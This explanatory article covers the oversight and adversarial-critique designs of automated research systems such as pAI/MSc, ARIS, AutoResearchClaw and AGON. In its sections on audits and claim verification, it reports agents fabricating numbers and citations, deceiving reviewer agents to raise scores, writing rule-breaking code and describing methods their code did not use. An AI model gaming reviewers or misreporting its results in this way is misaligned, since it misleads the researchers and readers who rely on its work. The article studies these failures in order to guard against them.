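# Adversarial Critique Between AI Agents and Human-on-the-Loop Oversight in Automated Science

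## What does it mean to supervise automated research without approving each step?

Automated research systems use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to search the literature, plan studies, write and run code, analyse results and draft papers. Many divide this work among several agents, which are language models that act over many steps and can use tools such as a code runner or a literature search. Some agents produce the work, and others look for faults in it.

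A person still sets the aim and is responsible for the paper. In between, they can approve every step, watch and intervene occasionally, or stay out entirely. Engineers call the second arrangement human-on-the-loop oversight. It lets a researcher leave a run alone for hours, but nobody examines each step as it happens, so designers hand much of the checking to other agents.

### A small study, from question to paper

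Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model learns faster when it trains on short texts before long ones than when it trains on the same texts in random order. This hypothetical study follows the stages that *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes for the system of the same name, an open-source MIT project for research on machine learning theory.

The researcher types in the hypothesis. Agents search earlier work, judge whether the idea is new and feasible, and write a plan with concrete goals. The plan is an artifact, meaning a saved product that someone can inspect later, and so are the training script, table of results and draft paper that follow. In pAI/MSc, a fluent draft does not count as a success unless the required files are there to support it.

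Next the system decides whether the question needs experiments, mathematics or both. This one needs experiments, so an agent writes the training script and runs it. The agent that produces the work under review is the executor, and the agent that looks for faults in it is the reviewer agent. The reviewer agent reads the script and finds that the model given short texts first was trained for more steps than the other model, which would make it look better regardless of the order of the texts. The executor corrects the script and runs it again. This cycle of production, criticism and revision is called a critique loop, and it ends under a stated rule, such as stopping after three rounds or when no serious faults remain.

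Before the agents write anything up, the run reaches a gate, which it can pass only if a condition is met or a person agrees. The condition might be that both versions of the experiment finished and the results file is complete. At this stage, pAI/MSc checks whether the run should continue, return to its goals because the work is incomplete, or go back to brainstorming because the direction looks wrong. No person takes part in that decision, because the gates inside pAI/MSc are automatic.

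Meanwhile the researcher looks through the artifacts and notices a problem that the reviewer agent missed. Nearly all the short texts are children's stories, and the long ones are legal documents, so the experiment cannot separate length from difficulty. The researcher tells the system to take both short and long texts from a single newspaper archive. This is a steer, which Abdelmoneum and colleagues define as a deliberate human intervention that changes the direction, constraints or scope of a run. If the system returns to an earlier stage on its own, that does not count as a steer.

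The repeated experiment shows a smaller advantage for short texts. Agents write the paper, proofread it and score it, and a final automatic gate checks the files and the score. Then the researcher reads the manuscript and decides whether to submit it, a decision that only a person can make.

### In, on and out of the loop

During the run, this researcher was on the loop, which means they could redirect the system, but it would have kept running if they had stepped away. With a human in the loop, the system would have stopped for approval after the plan, the script and the results. With the human out of the loop, it would have gone from hypothesis to finished paper with nobody in a position to redirect it.

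The usual definitions of the three terms come from the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, sets them out as a common way of classing robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement:

- A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
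- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch (2013) later matched these terms to those in a 2012 US Defense Department directive. The on-the-loop type appears there as a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", which is a kind of autonomous weapon system, so a weapon under human supervision still counts as autonomous under the directive.

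Human Rights Watch warned that a weapon with a human on the loop is effectively out of the loop if the supervision is very limited, and it classed such weapons as fully autonomous. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supports autonomous weapons, wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Supervision of research can fail in the same way through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The time pressure on a weapon's operator applies less directly to research. The operator may have seconds before an irreversible act, whereas a computational study leaves files that people can check later, and most errors in it waste only time and money until someone publishes or relies on the result.

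The idea of supervising a machine at a distance is older than the weapons debate. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles that search for, handle and recover objects under water. Robots that could do such work alone did not exist. As Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, recount, Sheridan and Verplank therefore proposed supervisory control, in which people assign tasks to one or more machines and then monitor them. They also drew up a scale of levels of automation, so that designers could gain some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. Their table filled three pages. Most later authors use a condensed version:

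| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
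| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At level 5 a human is in the loop, and at level 10 the human is out of it. On-the-loop supervision starts at level 6, where the computer acts unless someone objects in time. At levels 7 and 8 an objection comes too late to stop that step, but during a long run a person who learns of one step can still change the next.

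That qualification points to a weakness in the scale. The original table's title limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems of people and machines. Sheridan eventually expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken it. Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a true order. A computer that narrows the options ranks near the bottom, yet it has considerable power if the person has no other way to learn what the options were. A literature agent that picks twenty papers out of two thousand is in that position. Johnson and colleagues also observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. A research system may need no help to run a script but a great deal of help to decide whether the script tests anything interesting.

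### Real systems mix the three

The AI Scientist, presented by the company Sakana AI in 2024, was the first widely noticed system to cover the whole path from idea to paper. *Build Your Personalized Research Group* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) traces what came next. The AI Scientist combined a coding agent with a programmed series of calls to a language model, and users had to supply a code template. Its 2025 successor dropped the template and searched through many versions of the code instead. Agent Laboratory, also from 2025, gave the whole workflow to agents but kept three fixed stages: literature review, experiments and report writing. Google's AI co-scientist ran specialised agents in parallel without a single fixed sequence. In October 2025, Li and colleagues released freephdlabor, in which a manager agent reads each result and chooses the next step. In March 2026, pAI/MSc returned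 to a fixed order of stages, with 23 specialised agents. It can go back to earlier stages for repairs and use the second AI Scientist to run its experiments. Also in early 2026, InternAgent-1.5 aimed at long autonomous investigations across several sciences, while ClawdLab and Beach.Science provided shared platforms with rules and audit trails for many agents.

None of these designs fits neatly under one of the three labels. pAI/MSc, for example, can fall under all three at different times. Its simplest run takes 15 to 40 minutes and costs $2 to $10, while a campaign of several runs towards a full paper takes 6 to 12 hours and costs $100 to $400. During that time the researcher can pause the run, add instructions or files, or restart from a named stage, which is on-the-loop supervision. If the researcher is asleep, the run is effectively out of the loop for those hours. The designers also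 encourage the system to stop and ask for direction when another round would add little, which briefly puts the human in the loop.

The researcher must make the final check, however freely the agents worked before. Abdelmoneum and colleagues leave the researcher responsible for novelty, correctness, faithful citation and the decision to publish. Software cannot enforce this check on its own, because it cannot control what the researcher does with a manuscript after delivering it. The check's effectiveness therefore depends on how carefully the researcher reads the manuscript.

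Labels are therefore a poor guide to how much control a person has. Li and colleagues describe freephdlabor as "human-in-the-loop" because a researcher can interrupt the agents, correct them and supply missing knowledge. But the agents carry on if nobody interrupts, so by the definitions above the human is on the loop. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a guide for Harvard researchers, does not use these terms. It recommends putting explicit review points between stages, matching the agent's autonomy to the stakes, and keeping greater autonomy for well-defined tasks where little can go wrong.

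### The missing score

A task is often well defined in this sense because it can be scored automatically. Abdelmoneum and colleagues compare their problem with AutoResearch, a system in which an agent improves the training code of a language model. The agent edits a single file, and each run stops after five minutes. Each run produces one number, validation bits-per-byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it did not see in training; lower is better. A person can leave such a system alone overnight and see in the morning which edits improved the score.

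Even a scored task needs checking, because an agent can write code that scores well without doing what was intended, for instance by letting test data leak into training. The Kempner Institute advises researchers to read the code behind any reported result. Still, the supervisor of a scored task knows what success would look like and gets an answer within minutes.

Open-ended research offers much less of this. The study of short and long texts did measure how fast each model learned, but the result looked better before the researcher redirected the work than after, because the easy children's stories had inflated the advantage. An agent told to maximise that result would have had a reason to keep the flaw. The measurement did not match the question the study was asking, and no score computed from the measurement alone could have revealed the mismatch.

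Abdelmoneum and colleagues give further reasons why a single score fails. The range of possible studies has no fixed boundary. A result's importance may become clear only after years, as with the long-ignored papers that historians of science call sleeping beauties. Once a measure of research quality becomes a target, people and machines can learn to game it. A program can confirm that a file exists, that a figure matches its data, or that a calculation is right, but no short-term number captures the novelty, correctness and lasting value of a whole paper.

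Designers have filled the gap with substitutes, chiefly language models that review papers and score them. The AI Scientist and pAI/MSc both use an automated reviewer. In pAI/MSc, the scores determine whether a draft goes back for revision, and they are not offered as estimates of the chance that a journal or conference would accept the paper. The system can guarantee that the required files are present and in order, but not that their contents are true. A supervisor who relies on an automated reviewer's score is trusting one language model's assessment of another's work, which is much weaker evidence than a measured result.

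### Ten steers instead of a thousand prompts

pAI/MSc grew out of its builders' experience of supervising AI much more closely. Even with the leading models and coding agents, they often needed about a thousand prompts to turn a strong idea into a solid manuscript on machine-learning theory, when they could do it at all. They acknowledge that poor prompting on their part may account for some of this. The figure also reflects the systems available at the time. In February 2026 they judged the output of agentic systems to be below serious academic standards, and developers have released stronger models since.

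Their goal is to get from a strong hypothesis to a paper of serious academic quality with at most ten steers. In tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, the goal is to cut human instruction from about a million to about a thousand. On those figures, an average prompt was previously a thousand tokens, or a page or more of text, and an average steer would be a hundred, or a short paragraph. A short paragraph is enough to tell the system to use a newspaper archive but rarely enough to repair a training script, so the agents have to find and fix most technical faults themselves.

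Abdelmoneum and colleagues present ten as a target, not a measured result. They think a convincing test would need repeated runs on several kinds of task, a log of every human intervention, and experts to judge the resulting theorems and manuscripts. Such a log would still miss the reading that supervision involves. The researcher in the invented study had to read through the training texts before finding anything to object to, and a count of steers would include only the objection. A run with two steers may have needed little correction, or its supervisor may have looked at very little. Distinguishing these cases would also require a record of which artifacts the supervisor opened and how closely they read them.

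## How is a loop of agents that criticise one another built?

A critique loop needs an executor, a reviewer agent and a rule for ending the exchange. Its designers also decide what the reviewer agent may read, whether the reviewer's verdict can delay the run, and which other agents take part. In *ARIS*, Yang, Li and Li (2026) describe these choices in detail for their open-source system of the same name, which automates machine learning research.

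The loop's designers assume that a single agent is unreliable on a long task. They worry less about a crash than about a run that only seems to have succeeded. In such a run, the agent may misreport real results, or the paper may claim more than the results support, and a reader who trusts the agent's account accepts the mistake. The designers admit that their assumption may underrate current agents, but they think strictness is worthwhile in research.

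### One round of the ARIS loop

A round has four steps:

1. The executor produces an artifact, such as a script, an experiment design or a section of a paper.
2. The reviewer agent scores it out of 10 against set criteria and returns a list of things to fix.
3. The executor works through the list. It may rewrite a passage, correct code or, if the reviewer agent wants new evidence and the user allows it, run another experiment.
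4. A convergence check decides whether the artifact is good enough for now or needs another round.

The loop ends when the score is above 6 and the executor has resolved every critical item, or after four rounds regardless of the score. Users can change both numbers. A supervisor who leaves the loop running overnight needs to know which condition ended it, because a loop that reached the round limit may have left serious faults in place.

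The wording of the stopping rule matters because the agents read it in an instruction file written in ordinary prose. A September 2026 version of that file, wanshuiyin's *auto-review-loop skill (ARIS)*, requires both a score of at least 6 and a verdict of "ready" or "almost". A score of 8 therefore cannot end the loop if the reviewer agent also writes "not ready". An older wording joined the two conditions with "or", so an agent following it could have stopped on the score alone.

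If an experiment fails, the executor sorts the failure into a known type, applies the matching remedy and tries again, by default up to three times. It must try at least two different remedies before it marks an item as unresolved, and a third model can then offer a diagnosis. The developers add two rules on the ARIS project page to save money. The executor skips any experiment that needs more than four hours on a graphics processor and flags it for a person. It also chooses the cheaper option when either a new experiment or more cautious wording would answer a criticism, so an unattended loop will tend to soften claims that a researcher might have preferred to test.

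An executor can also accept criticism too readily. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pairs a producer with a critic at every stage from idea to paper. One reviewer agent read only the abstract of an earlier paper and wrongly claimed that it clashed with a new idea. The agent in charge of the idea changed it to avoid the supposed clash without checking the claim, and after several such rounds only a safe and uninteresting benchmark proposal was left. At its stricter settings, ARIS lets the executor dispute a criticism, but the reviewer agent that made the criticism then rules on the dispute.

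Yang and colleagues documented one overnight run. In about eight hours, the system completed four rounds, launched more than 20 experiments and removed claims that the evidence did not support. The reviewer agent's score rose from 5.0 to 6.5, 6.8, 7.0 and finally 7.5. The largest gain came in the first round, when the executor fixed a mismatch between the paper's assumptions and its model and toned down some claims. The last half point came from formatting changes, which did not improve the science. The score had passed 6 in the first round, so the loop presumably continued because critical items were still open or the user had set a higher threshold. The developers warn that such a loop is expected to produce a high score, since the executor revises the paper to satisfy the reviewer agent.

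### What the reviewer agent reads and remembers

In ARIS, the executor tells the reviewer agent where the files are and what the review is for, and the reviewer reads the files itself. If it relied on the executor's summary, it would be judging the summary instead of the work. In the invented study of short and long texts, the executor could truthfully have reported that both models trained on the same material, but the reviewer would have had to read the script to find that one trained for more steps.

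ARIS has three levels of access, and each would expose different faults in that study:

- With document-only access, the reviewer agent reads the manuscript. It could notice that a conclusion does not follow from a table.
- With artifact-augmented access, it also reads supporting files such as the results. It could notice that the table does not match them.
- With repository-level access, it inspects the code and everything the code produced. It could find the extra training steps.

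Repository-level review may send private code to the company that runs the reviewing model. Yang and colleagues advise against such review for sensitive projects unless an approved local reviewer is available, and ARIS did not yet include one.

The ban on summaries also leaves the executor some influence, because it still chooses which files to list. At the default severity level in wanshuiyin's September instructions, the executor controls what the reviewer agent sees. The reviewer agent searches the repository itself only at the highest of the three levels, "nightmare".

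Designers must also decide whether the reviewer agent remembers earlier rounds. A fresh reviewer starts a new conversation each time and judges the current version with no record of earlier rounds. A continuing reviewer can check whether the executor dealt with its earlier complaints, but its earlier impressions may bias the new review. Yang and colleagues use fresh reviewers by default and continuing ones where following up on old complaints matters more.

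The project's developers trace this preference to a run on a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The score rose from 3 to 8 over one continuing conversation. They attribute the rise to a narrative that built up over the rounds, and say that the reviewer agent had begun to defend its earlier criticism instead of reading the current version. One run is weak evidence for this. The paper may simply have improved, and a reviewer agent that defended its criticism should have kept the score low. Also showing the final draft to a fresh reviewer agent would have helped distinguish these explanations.

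ARIS is inconsistent about starting a new conversation for every round. Its project page presents this as a hard rule, but in the September instructions the standard OpenAI reviewer keeps one conversation throughout. Those instructions also include a compromise option, in which a new reviewer agent starts each round with written notes on earlier suspicions.

### Criticism before there is a draft

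By the time agents review the draft, the system has already spent most of its budget on experiments. In pAI/MSc and AutoResearchClaw, agents therefore argue over the plan as well.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues found that a single planning agent settled too quickly on generic projects that looked reasonable. They replaced it with three agents that have competing aims. One pushes for a timely question that practitioners care about, another for rigorous and possibly new mathematics, and the third for a paper with an accurate and compelling story. The agents debate in rounds, and the rules for combining their proposals require them to resolve each disagreement openly instead of averaging their positions. In the designers' experience, debate alone was not enough, and plans improved further once each agent had an explicit goal.

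Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, built a similar panel into a 23-stage system that takes a research idea through a literature search and experiments to a finished paper. The system runs its code in isolated containers, tries to repair failed experiments, and stores lessons for later runs. It also checks numbers and citations before it exports a paper. The researcher can choose how often it stops for human input.

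When AutoResearchClaw forms hypotheses, an Innovator proposes risky ones, a Pragmatist asks whether they can be tested with the available hardware and time, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses. A synthesizer then turns the argument into two to four hypotheses that an experiment could refute, each with the comparisons it would require. In the study of text length, a Contrarian might have pointed out, before anyone trained a model, that children's stories are easier than legal documents.

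After the experiments, a different panel examines the results. An Optimist points to strong findings. A Skeptic questions their statistical significance and looks for other factors that could explain them. A Methodologist checks whether someone else could reproduce the work and whether test data leaked into training. A synthesizer then separates supported claims from unsupported ones before any agent starts writing. Liu and colleagues added both panels because nothing built into a model makes it try to refute an idea it has proposed.

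The roles change with the field. For particle physics, the hypothesis panel has a Theorist, a Phenomenologist who works out what a theory predicts for measurements, and an Experimentalist who considers detectors and background signals.

Liu and colleagues also tried panels of two, three and five agents, with ten runs for each size. Two agents fell into arguing for and against, and the diversity of their hypotheses dropped by 23%. Five agents used 67% more tokens than three but added only 8% more diversity, because the extra agents mostly echoed the others. These figures don't measure how good the hypotheses were.

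A panel may also agree on a study that someone has already published. The literature agent in pAI/MSc begins by assuming that the central claim is already known and searches for evidence that it is. It labels each claim as open, partly known, known, or equivalent to a known result. If it labels a claim as known or equivalent, the system must reformulate the contribution or show that the older work does not cover it.

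An "open" label means only that the search found nothing, so the idea may already have been published. Sun and colleagues call this danger the 101st-paper trap. After reading a hundred papers, an agent proposes the natural next idea, which is already in the hundred-and-first. Their remedy is to read more papers, and AGON reads roughly 400 to 2,000 for each topic.

For projects that need both mathematics and experiments, Abdelmoneum and colleagues keep two groups of agents apart. The groups share a division of the work and a list of intended claims, but not their full working notes. When they shared too much too early, they began to adopt the same framing and each other's blind spots, and their results matched better but were weaker. The groups now exchange information only at set points, mainly before the system combines their results and at the start of a new cycle.

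If the theory agents assume that a model sees each text only once, experimenters who have adopted that assumption will never test it. Independent experimenters may repeat some texts and find that the theorem no longer predicts the outcome. The case for separating the two groups rests on the designers' experience with their own system, not on a controlled comparison.

### A cap that good writing cannot lift

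Agents write fluently, and in a single overall score good prose can make up for missing evidence. Abdelmoneum and colleagues guard against this with five yes-or-no tests, which they call hard blockers. A draft is blocked if:

- the introduction states no explicit research question;
- the main findings have no pointers to evidence;
- placeholders or unfinished sections remain;
- critical experimental results are missing;
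- formal claims have neither a proof sketch nor a record of verification.

If a draft has any blockers, the reviewer agent's score for it is capped at 4.

Suppose the study of text length reaches this stage, and the researcher has set the final gate to require a score of 8. The reviewer agent would give the draft an 8 for its clarity and organisation, but the draft makes three claims without pointing to any evidence: that training on short texts first cuts training time by 6%, that the advantage grows with the size of the model, and that short texts help because the model learns grammar from them first. These unsupported claims lower the score from 8 to 4, and the gate returns the draft to the writing agent.

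More polish would not raise the score at this point, since a draft that would otherwise earn a 10 would still receive a 4. With an ordinary average of ten equally weighted criteria, complete failure on evidence would lower the score by at most one point, and better prose could make up for some of that.

The writing agent now looks for the evidence behind each claim. The 6% figure comes from the results file, so the agent adds a pointer to the right row and to the training logs. No run used a larger model, so the agent deletes the claim about size. Nothing in the experiment shows why short texts helped, so the agent moves the explanation to the discussion and labels it a conjecture. At the second review the draft has no blockers, so the cap no longer applies, and the reviewer agent gives the draft an 8. The prose is no better and the paper claims less, but a reader can trace the claims that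 remain.

The blocker tests only whether a pointer exists. If the row in the results file showed 4% instead of 6%, a reviewer agent that did not open the file would still pass the draft. Catching that error takes a separate audit of the numbers.

### Different models or different roles?

All these agents can run on one language model with different instructions. When Liu and colleagues compared AutoResearchClaw with other systems, they used the same OpenAI model throughout, so the Innovator and the Contrarian differed only in their roles.

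ARIS pairs models from different families, meaning different lineages or developers. In its standard setup, a Claude model from Anthropic does the work and a GPT model from OpenAI reviews it, or the reverse. Models from the same family are likely to behave similarly and make the same errors, so one may overlook what the other missed. Yang and colleagues base the pairing on earlier studies in which mixed groups of models produced more varied criticism. They recommend it but do not enforce it, and have not yet compared it with review within one family. They use only two agents because a larger committee would cost more and need more coordination.

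On the project page, the developers go further and state that the two families share neither training data nor blind spots. The experience of Sun and colleagues suggests that this claim is too strong. Reviewer agents built on several companies' models gave high scores to one of the team's drafts, although human readers found its abstract absurd from the first sentence. Using a different model family can remove some shared errors, but the agents may still have a shared blind spot, a kind of error that they all tend to miss. Sun and colleagues responded by adding agents that check, between rounds of revision, whether the text still reads like human scientific writing.

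pAI/MSc has an optional mode, counsel, that uses three families at once. Three models each complete the same task in separate copies of the project. The defaults in March 2026 were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. None of them sees the others' work until all have produced a version of their own, so an early draft cannot pull the rest towards it. The models then criticise one another over several rounds, and a fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, combines the strongest parts into a single version. The designers use counsel for literature reviews, experiment design and writing, where they expect disagreement to be informative.

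### Who has the last word?

Counsel produces three candidate versions, which the system must reduce to one. Abdelmoneum and colleagues decided against a majority vote because they expect it to favour the blandest option. Instead, a model synthesises the three versions. A vote works well on a plain question, such as whether a script contains a bug, but three experiment designs may each contain a good idea that the others lack, and a synthesis can keep all three ideas. The synthesising model must also address the disagreements and give reasons for its choices, which a supervisor can inspect. But this one model decides the final version, and by default it belongs to the same family as one of the three competitors, whose version it may favour.

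AGON uses separate agents to attack the paper and to judge those attacks. Late in the writing stage, a "killer reviewer" builds the strongest case for rejecting the paper, including arguments that a hostile or inattentive reader might make. Another agent, acting as a conference area chair, decides which attacks the paper already answers. The writing agent deals only with the rest, so, at least for these attacks, it does not have to obey every criticism as the overly compliant agent described earlier did.

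A verdict can be advisory or blocking. In ARIS, the experiment code audit is advisory. A failed audit does not stop the run, but later stages cannot mark the affected claims as fully supported until an agent resolves the problem. In pAI/MSc, the cap can block a draft.

AutoResearchClaw has shown the drawbacks of both. In one unattended run, it compared eight ways of doing cross-validation, a technique for testing a model on data held back from training. All eight gave identical results. An automatic check flagged the problem, but only as a warning, so the run continued and the system wrote a complete paper around a comparison that could not answer the research question. A blocking check would have stopped the run much earlier.

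The system does block the drafting of a paper when it has no usable measurements. In a test of different levels of human involvement, 11 of the 13 runs that produced no valid paper stopped at this block. The causes ranged from missing software to experiments too large for the budget, but the system responded to them all in the same way. Liu and colleagues think the block is right as a safety check, and they propose that the system also show what went wrong earlier in the run. Blocking suits faults that a clear test can establish, such as a missing results file. Advice is safer when a verdict depends on taste, because a mistaken block could halt good work.

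### When should the agents stop?

Early versions of pAI/MSc often kept revising long after the main results were in place, which wasted money and sometimes made the work worse through over-editing or scope drift. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning and add that a long loop may tailor the paper to one reviewing model's preferences.

A fixed number of rounds keeps the cost predictable but can end the work while serious faults remain. A convergence rule responds to the state of the work, but it is only as good as the verdict behind it. Most of these loops use both:

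| Loop | Ends when the work passes | Ends in any case |
|---|---|---|
| ARIS, review of a draft | Score above 6 and no critical items open | After 4 rounds |
| pAI/MSc, final paper | Required files present and review score high enough | At a limit on revisions that the user can set |
| AutoResearchClaw, experiments | Agents decide that the evidence supports the hypothesis | After 10 rounds for each set of hypotheses, and 2 sets |
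| AGON, proposals | Reviewer agent marks the proposal as ready | At a maximum number of versions |
| AGON, ideas | Version number high enough for the score, and new literature changes nothing | No separate limit |

In AutoResearchClaw, the agents decide after each analysis whether to proceed, refine the experiment or form new hypotheses. Once they reach the limits, the system moves on to writing even if they last chose to refine the experiment or form new hypotheses. Later checks must then catch whatever the loop left unresolved.

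In AGON, a reviewer agent gives each idea a score *s*. Refinement can stop once the version number *v* satisfies *v* ≥ *s* − 2 and the latest literature search leaves the assessment of novelty and feasibility unchanged. An idea with a score of 4 can stop as early as version 2, while one with a score of 8 continues to at least version 6. Higher-scoring ideas therefore get more work, whereas in ARIS a high score ends the work.

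The score comes from a table that combines an idea's likelihood of success with its impact if it succeeds. An idea with a low chance of success but exceptional impact gets a 6, the same as a likely success with medium impact. Sun and colleagues introduced the table because reviewer agents tended to discard risky ideas too early.

A person can also end a loop. ARIS has a checkpoint, off by default, that puts a human in the loop. It pauses after every review and shows the user the score and the weaknesses. The user can approve the suggested fixes, replace them, skip some or stop the loop.

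### What the debate costs

Involving more models makes a pAI/MSc run slower and more expensive. A basic run that produces a formatted paper costs $10 to $40 and takes 30 to 90 minutes. Adding counsel raises the cost fivefold, to $50 to $200, and the time three- to fourfold, to two to five hours. If the system also searches through alternative proofs, a run costs $200 to $600 and takes four to ten hours. A run of AutoResearchClaw, which includes debate panels as standard, costs about $3 to $15 in model usage, but the two systems do different work, so the figures are not directly comparable.

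Abdelmoneum and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of counsel still needs evidence. A fair test would hold the budget constant by comparing the paper from one run with counsel to the best paper from five basic runs, which together cost the same.

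## How are claims tied to evidence that the writing agent cannot change?

An executor can often satisfy a reviewer agent by changing the text of a paper without changing the evidence. The result may be a run that only seems to have succeeded, which Yang and colleagues call plausible unsupported success.

A reviewer agent that sees only the manuscript cannot confirm a claim by discussing it further with the executor. If the reviewer asks whether the 6% saving in the study of short and long texts holds across repeated runs, the executor can repeat the experiment or add a sentence stating that the saving was stable, and the reviewer cannot tell which it did. Yang and colleagues also warn that the executor will deceive the reviewer if doing so raises the score faster. Designers therefore check claims against code, logs and result files, and some also stop the writing agent from editing those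 records.

### Three audits in ARIS

Yang and colleagues added a series of audits to ARIS after they found misleading experimental results through user reports and their own debugging. The audits cover the evaluation code, then the link from results to claims, then the manuscript.

In the first audit, a reviewer agent reads the evaluation code and its output and looks for five faults:

- Model-derived reference answers: a language model writes the answer key, so the score measures agreement with that model instead of correctness.
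- Self-normalised scores: a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 right, and the code divides by the 40 it answered, which gives 90% instead of 36%.
- Phantom results: the paper gives a saving of 6%, but the results file shows 4%.
- Dead code: the script defines a test with misspelled texts but never runs it, and the paper describes the test as part of the analysis.
- Scope inflation: the experiment used one small model and one newspaper archive, and the paper draws a conclusion about language models in general.

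The second audit compares each claim with the results and records a verdict in a claim ledger, which links the claim to the evidence for or against it. For the study of text length, the ledger might contain these entries:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts first cut training time by 6% | Average of five runs | Supported |
| The saving holds for any collection of texts | One newspaper archive | Partially supported |
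| Short texts first gave a more accurate final model | Final accuracy was slightly lower | Invalidated |

The project's inventory lists no reviewer model for this step, so the ledger appears to depend on the executor's own reading of its results. That makes the third audit more important, because there a fresh reviewer agent compares every quantitative claim in the manuscript with the ledger, the raw results and the configuration files. The reviewer would accept 5.96% rounded to 6%. It would object if the manuscript gave 10,000 training steps and the configuration file 8,000, or if the writing agent had reported the best of five runs as the typical result.

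ARIS keeps its records in ordinary text files, so the protection comes mainly from a second model checking the manuscript against the raw results. If an executor altered a results file before the audit, the manuscript would still match the file. Yang and colleagues have not yet run a controlled evaluation of the audits.

### A register that the writing agent can only read

While the experiments run, AutoResearchClaw builds a register of every value they produce, including averages, standard deviations and the results of individual runs. The writing agent can read this register but cannot modify it.

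Before anything enters the register, experiment code must report its measurements through a read-only module, so an agent cannot write code that redefines the score. The system also cuts off network access during the experiment, so the code cannot download ready-made results.

When writing starts, the system fills the tables from the register and gives them to the writing agent. After the draft is finished, a checker extracts every number and looks for it among the values for the same experimental condition. A number measured in the random-order condition therefore cannot be reported as a result for the short-texts-first condition. If an unmatched number appears in the abstract, the experiments or the results, the system rejects the draft. Elsewhere, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

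Liu and colleagues tested this verification by running the system with and without it on ten topics, with no human input. They made three attempts at each topic and kept the highest-scoring paper. With verification, 3 of the 10 papers reached the acceptance score of 5 out of 10. Without it, 5 did, but a manual check found that 3 of those 5 contained values that no run had measured. That left 2 accepted papers free of invented values, compared with 3 when verification was in place.

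Ten topics are too few to establish how much verification lowers the acceptance rate. Keeping the best-scoring attempt may also have favoured papers whose invented numbers looked impressive. The manual finding is harder to dismiss, because it shows that fabricated papers could earn a passing score. The average score was 5.62 with verification and 5.48 without it, so someone looking only at the averages would have had no reason to suspect fabrication.

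### Citations need a different check

References don't come from experiments, so AutoResearchClaw checks them against outside databases. It first looks up the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, in CrossRef. It then searches OpenAlex for a similar title, looks for a preprint identifier and finally tries Semantic Scholar. A language model then judges each reference's relevance and labels it verified, suspicious or hallucinated, and the system removes the ones labeled hallucinated.

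Fabricated references are also becoming more common in published papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found fabricated references in one in 277 papers indexed by the PubMed database in 2026, and a twelvefold rise in fabricated citations over two years.

A reference can be real and still not support the sentence that cites it. ARIS therefore checks whether the cited work exists, whether its details are correct, and whether it establishes the claim it is cited for. Yang and colleagues consider the last check the most revealing. Reviewer agents with web access recommend keeping, fixing, replacing or removing each reference, and a person approves the changes before submission.

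The trusted records can contain mistakes too. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found three invented references among 196 in papers by AutoResearchClaw. All three were the same entry, "SGD with Momentum", which came from a list of classic papers that ships with the system, not from the writing agent. Whoever compiled the list had given a real paper an informal title, and the software inserted the entry whenever the topic involved optimisation.

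### Auditing the finished paper

That finding came from a wider audit of 75 papers, 15 from each of five autonomous research systems. Meng and colleagues, who work at Google, built one of the five, ScientistOne. All the systems used the same language model and worked on the same five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. The audit asks four things:

- Does the reported score come back when someone runs the submitted code again?
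- Does the code break the rules of the task, for example by containing the answers to known test cases?
- Do the cited works exist?
- Does the method described in the paper match the code?

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers with rule-breaking code | Invented references | Methods matching the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
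| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Meng and colleagues had to adapt the four rival systems to tasks they were not designed for. They acknowledge that the original developers might have obtained better results, and they advise against comparing AI Scientist v2 with the others on rule-breaking or on how well the code matches the method.

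AutoResearchClaw's register may have stopped invented numbers even though few of the system's results could be reproduced. Some of its programs crashed because helper files were missing, and other scores changed because of random variation or a different version of the evaluator. But one paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had computed that number as an internal measure and presented it as the benchmark score. A register of measured values would not have caught this error, because the number was a measured value.

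Another AutoResearchClaw paper had a score within about 3% of the repeated result but described a different algorithm from the one in its code, a fault that checking the numbers could not have revealed. The paper described using a low-compute approximation to estimate the cost of each schedule, but the code ran the full simulator every time. Meng and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the system's design, in which the writing agent receives information about the experiments but does not see the code's logic.

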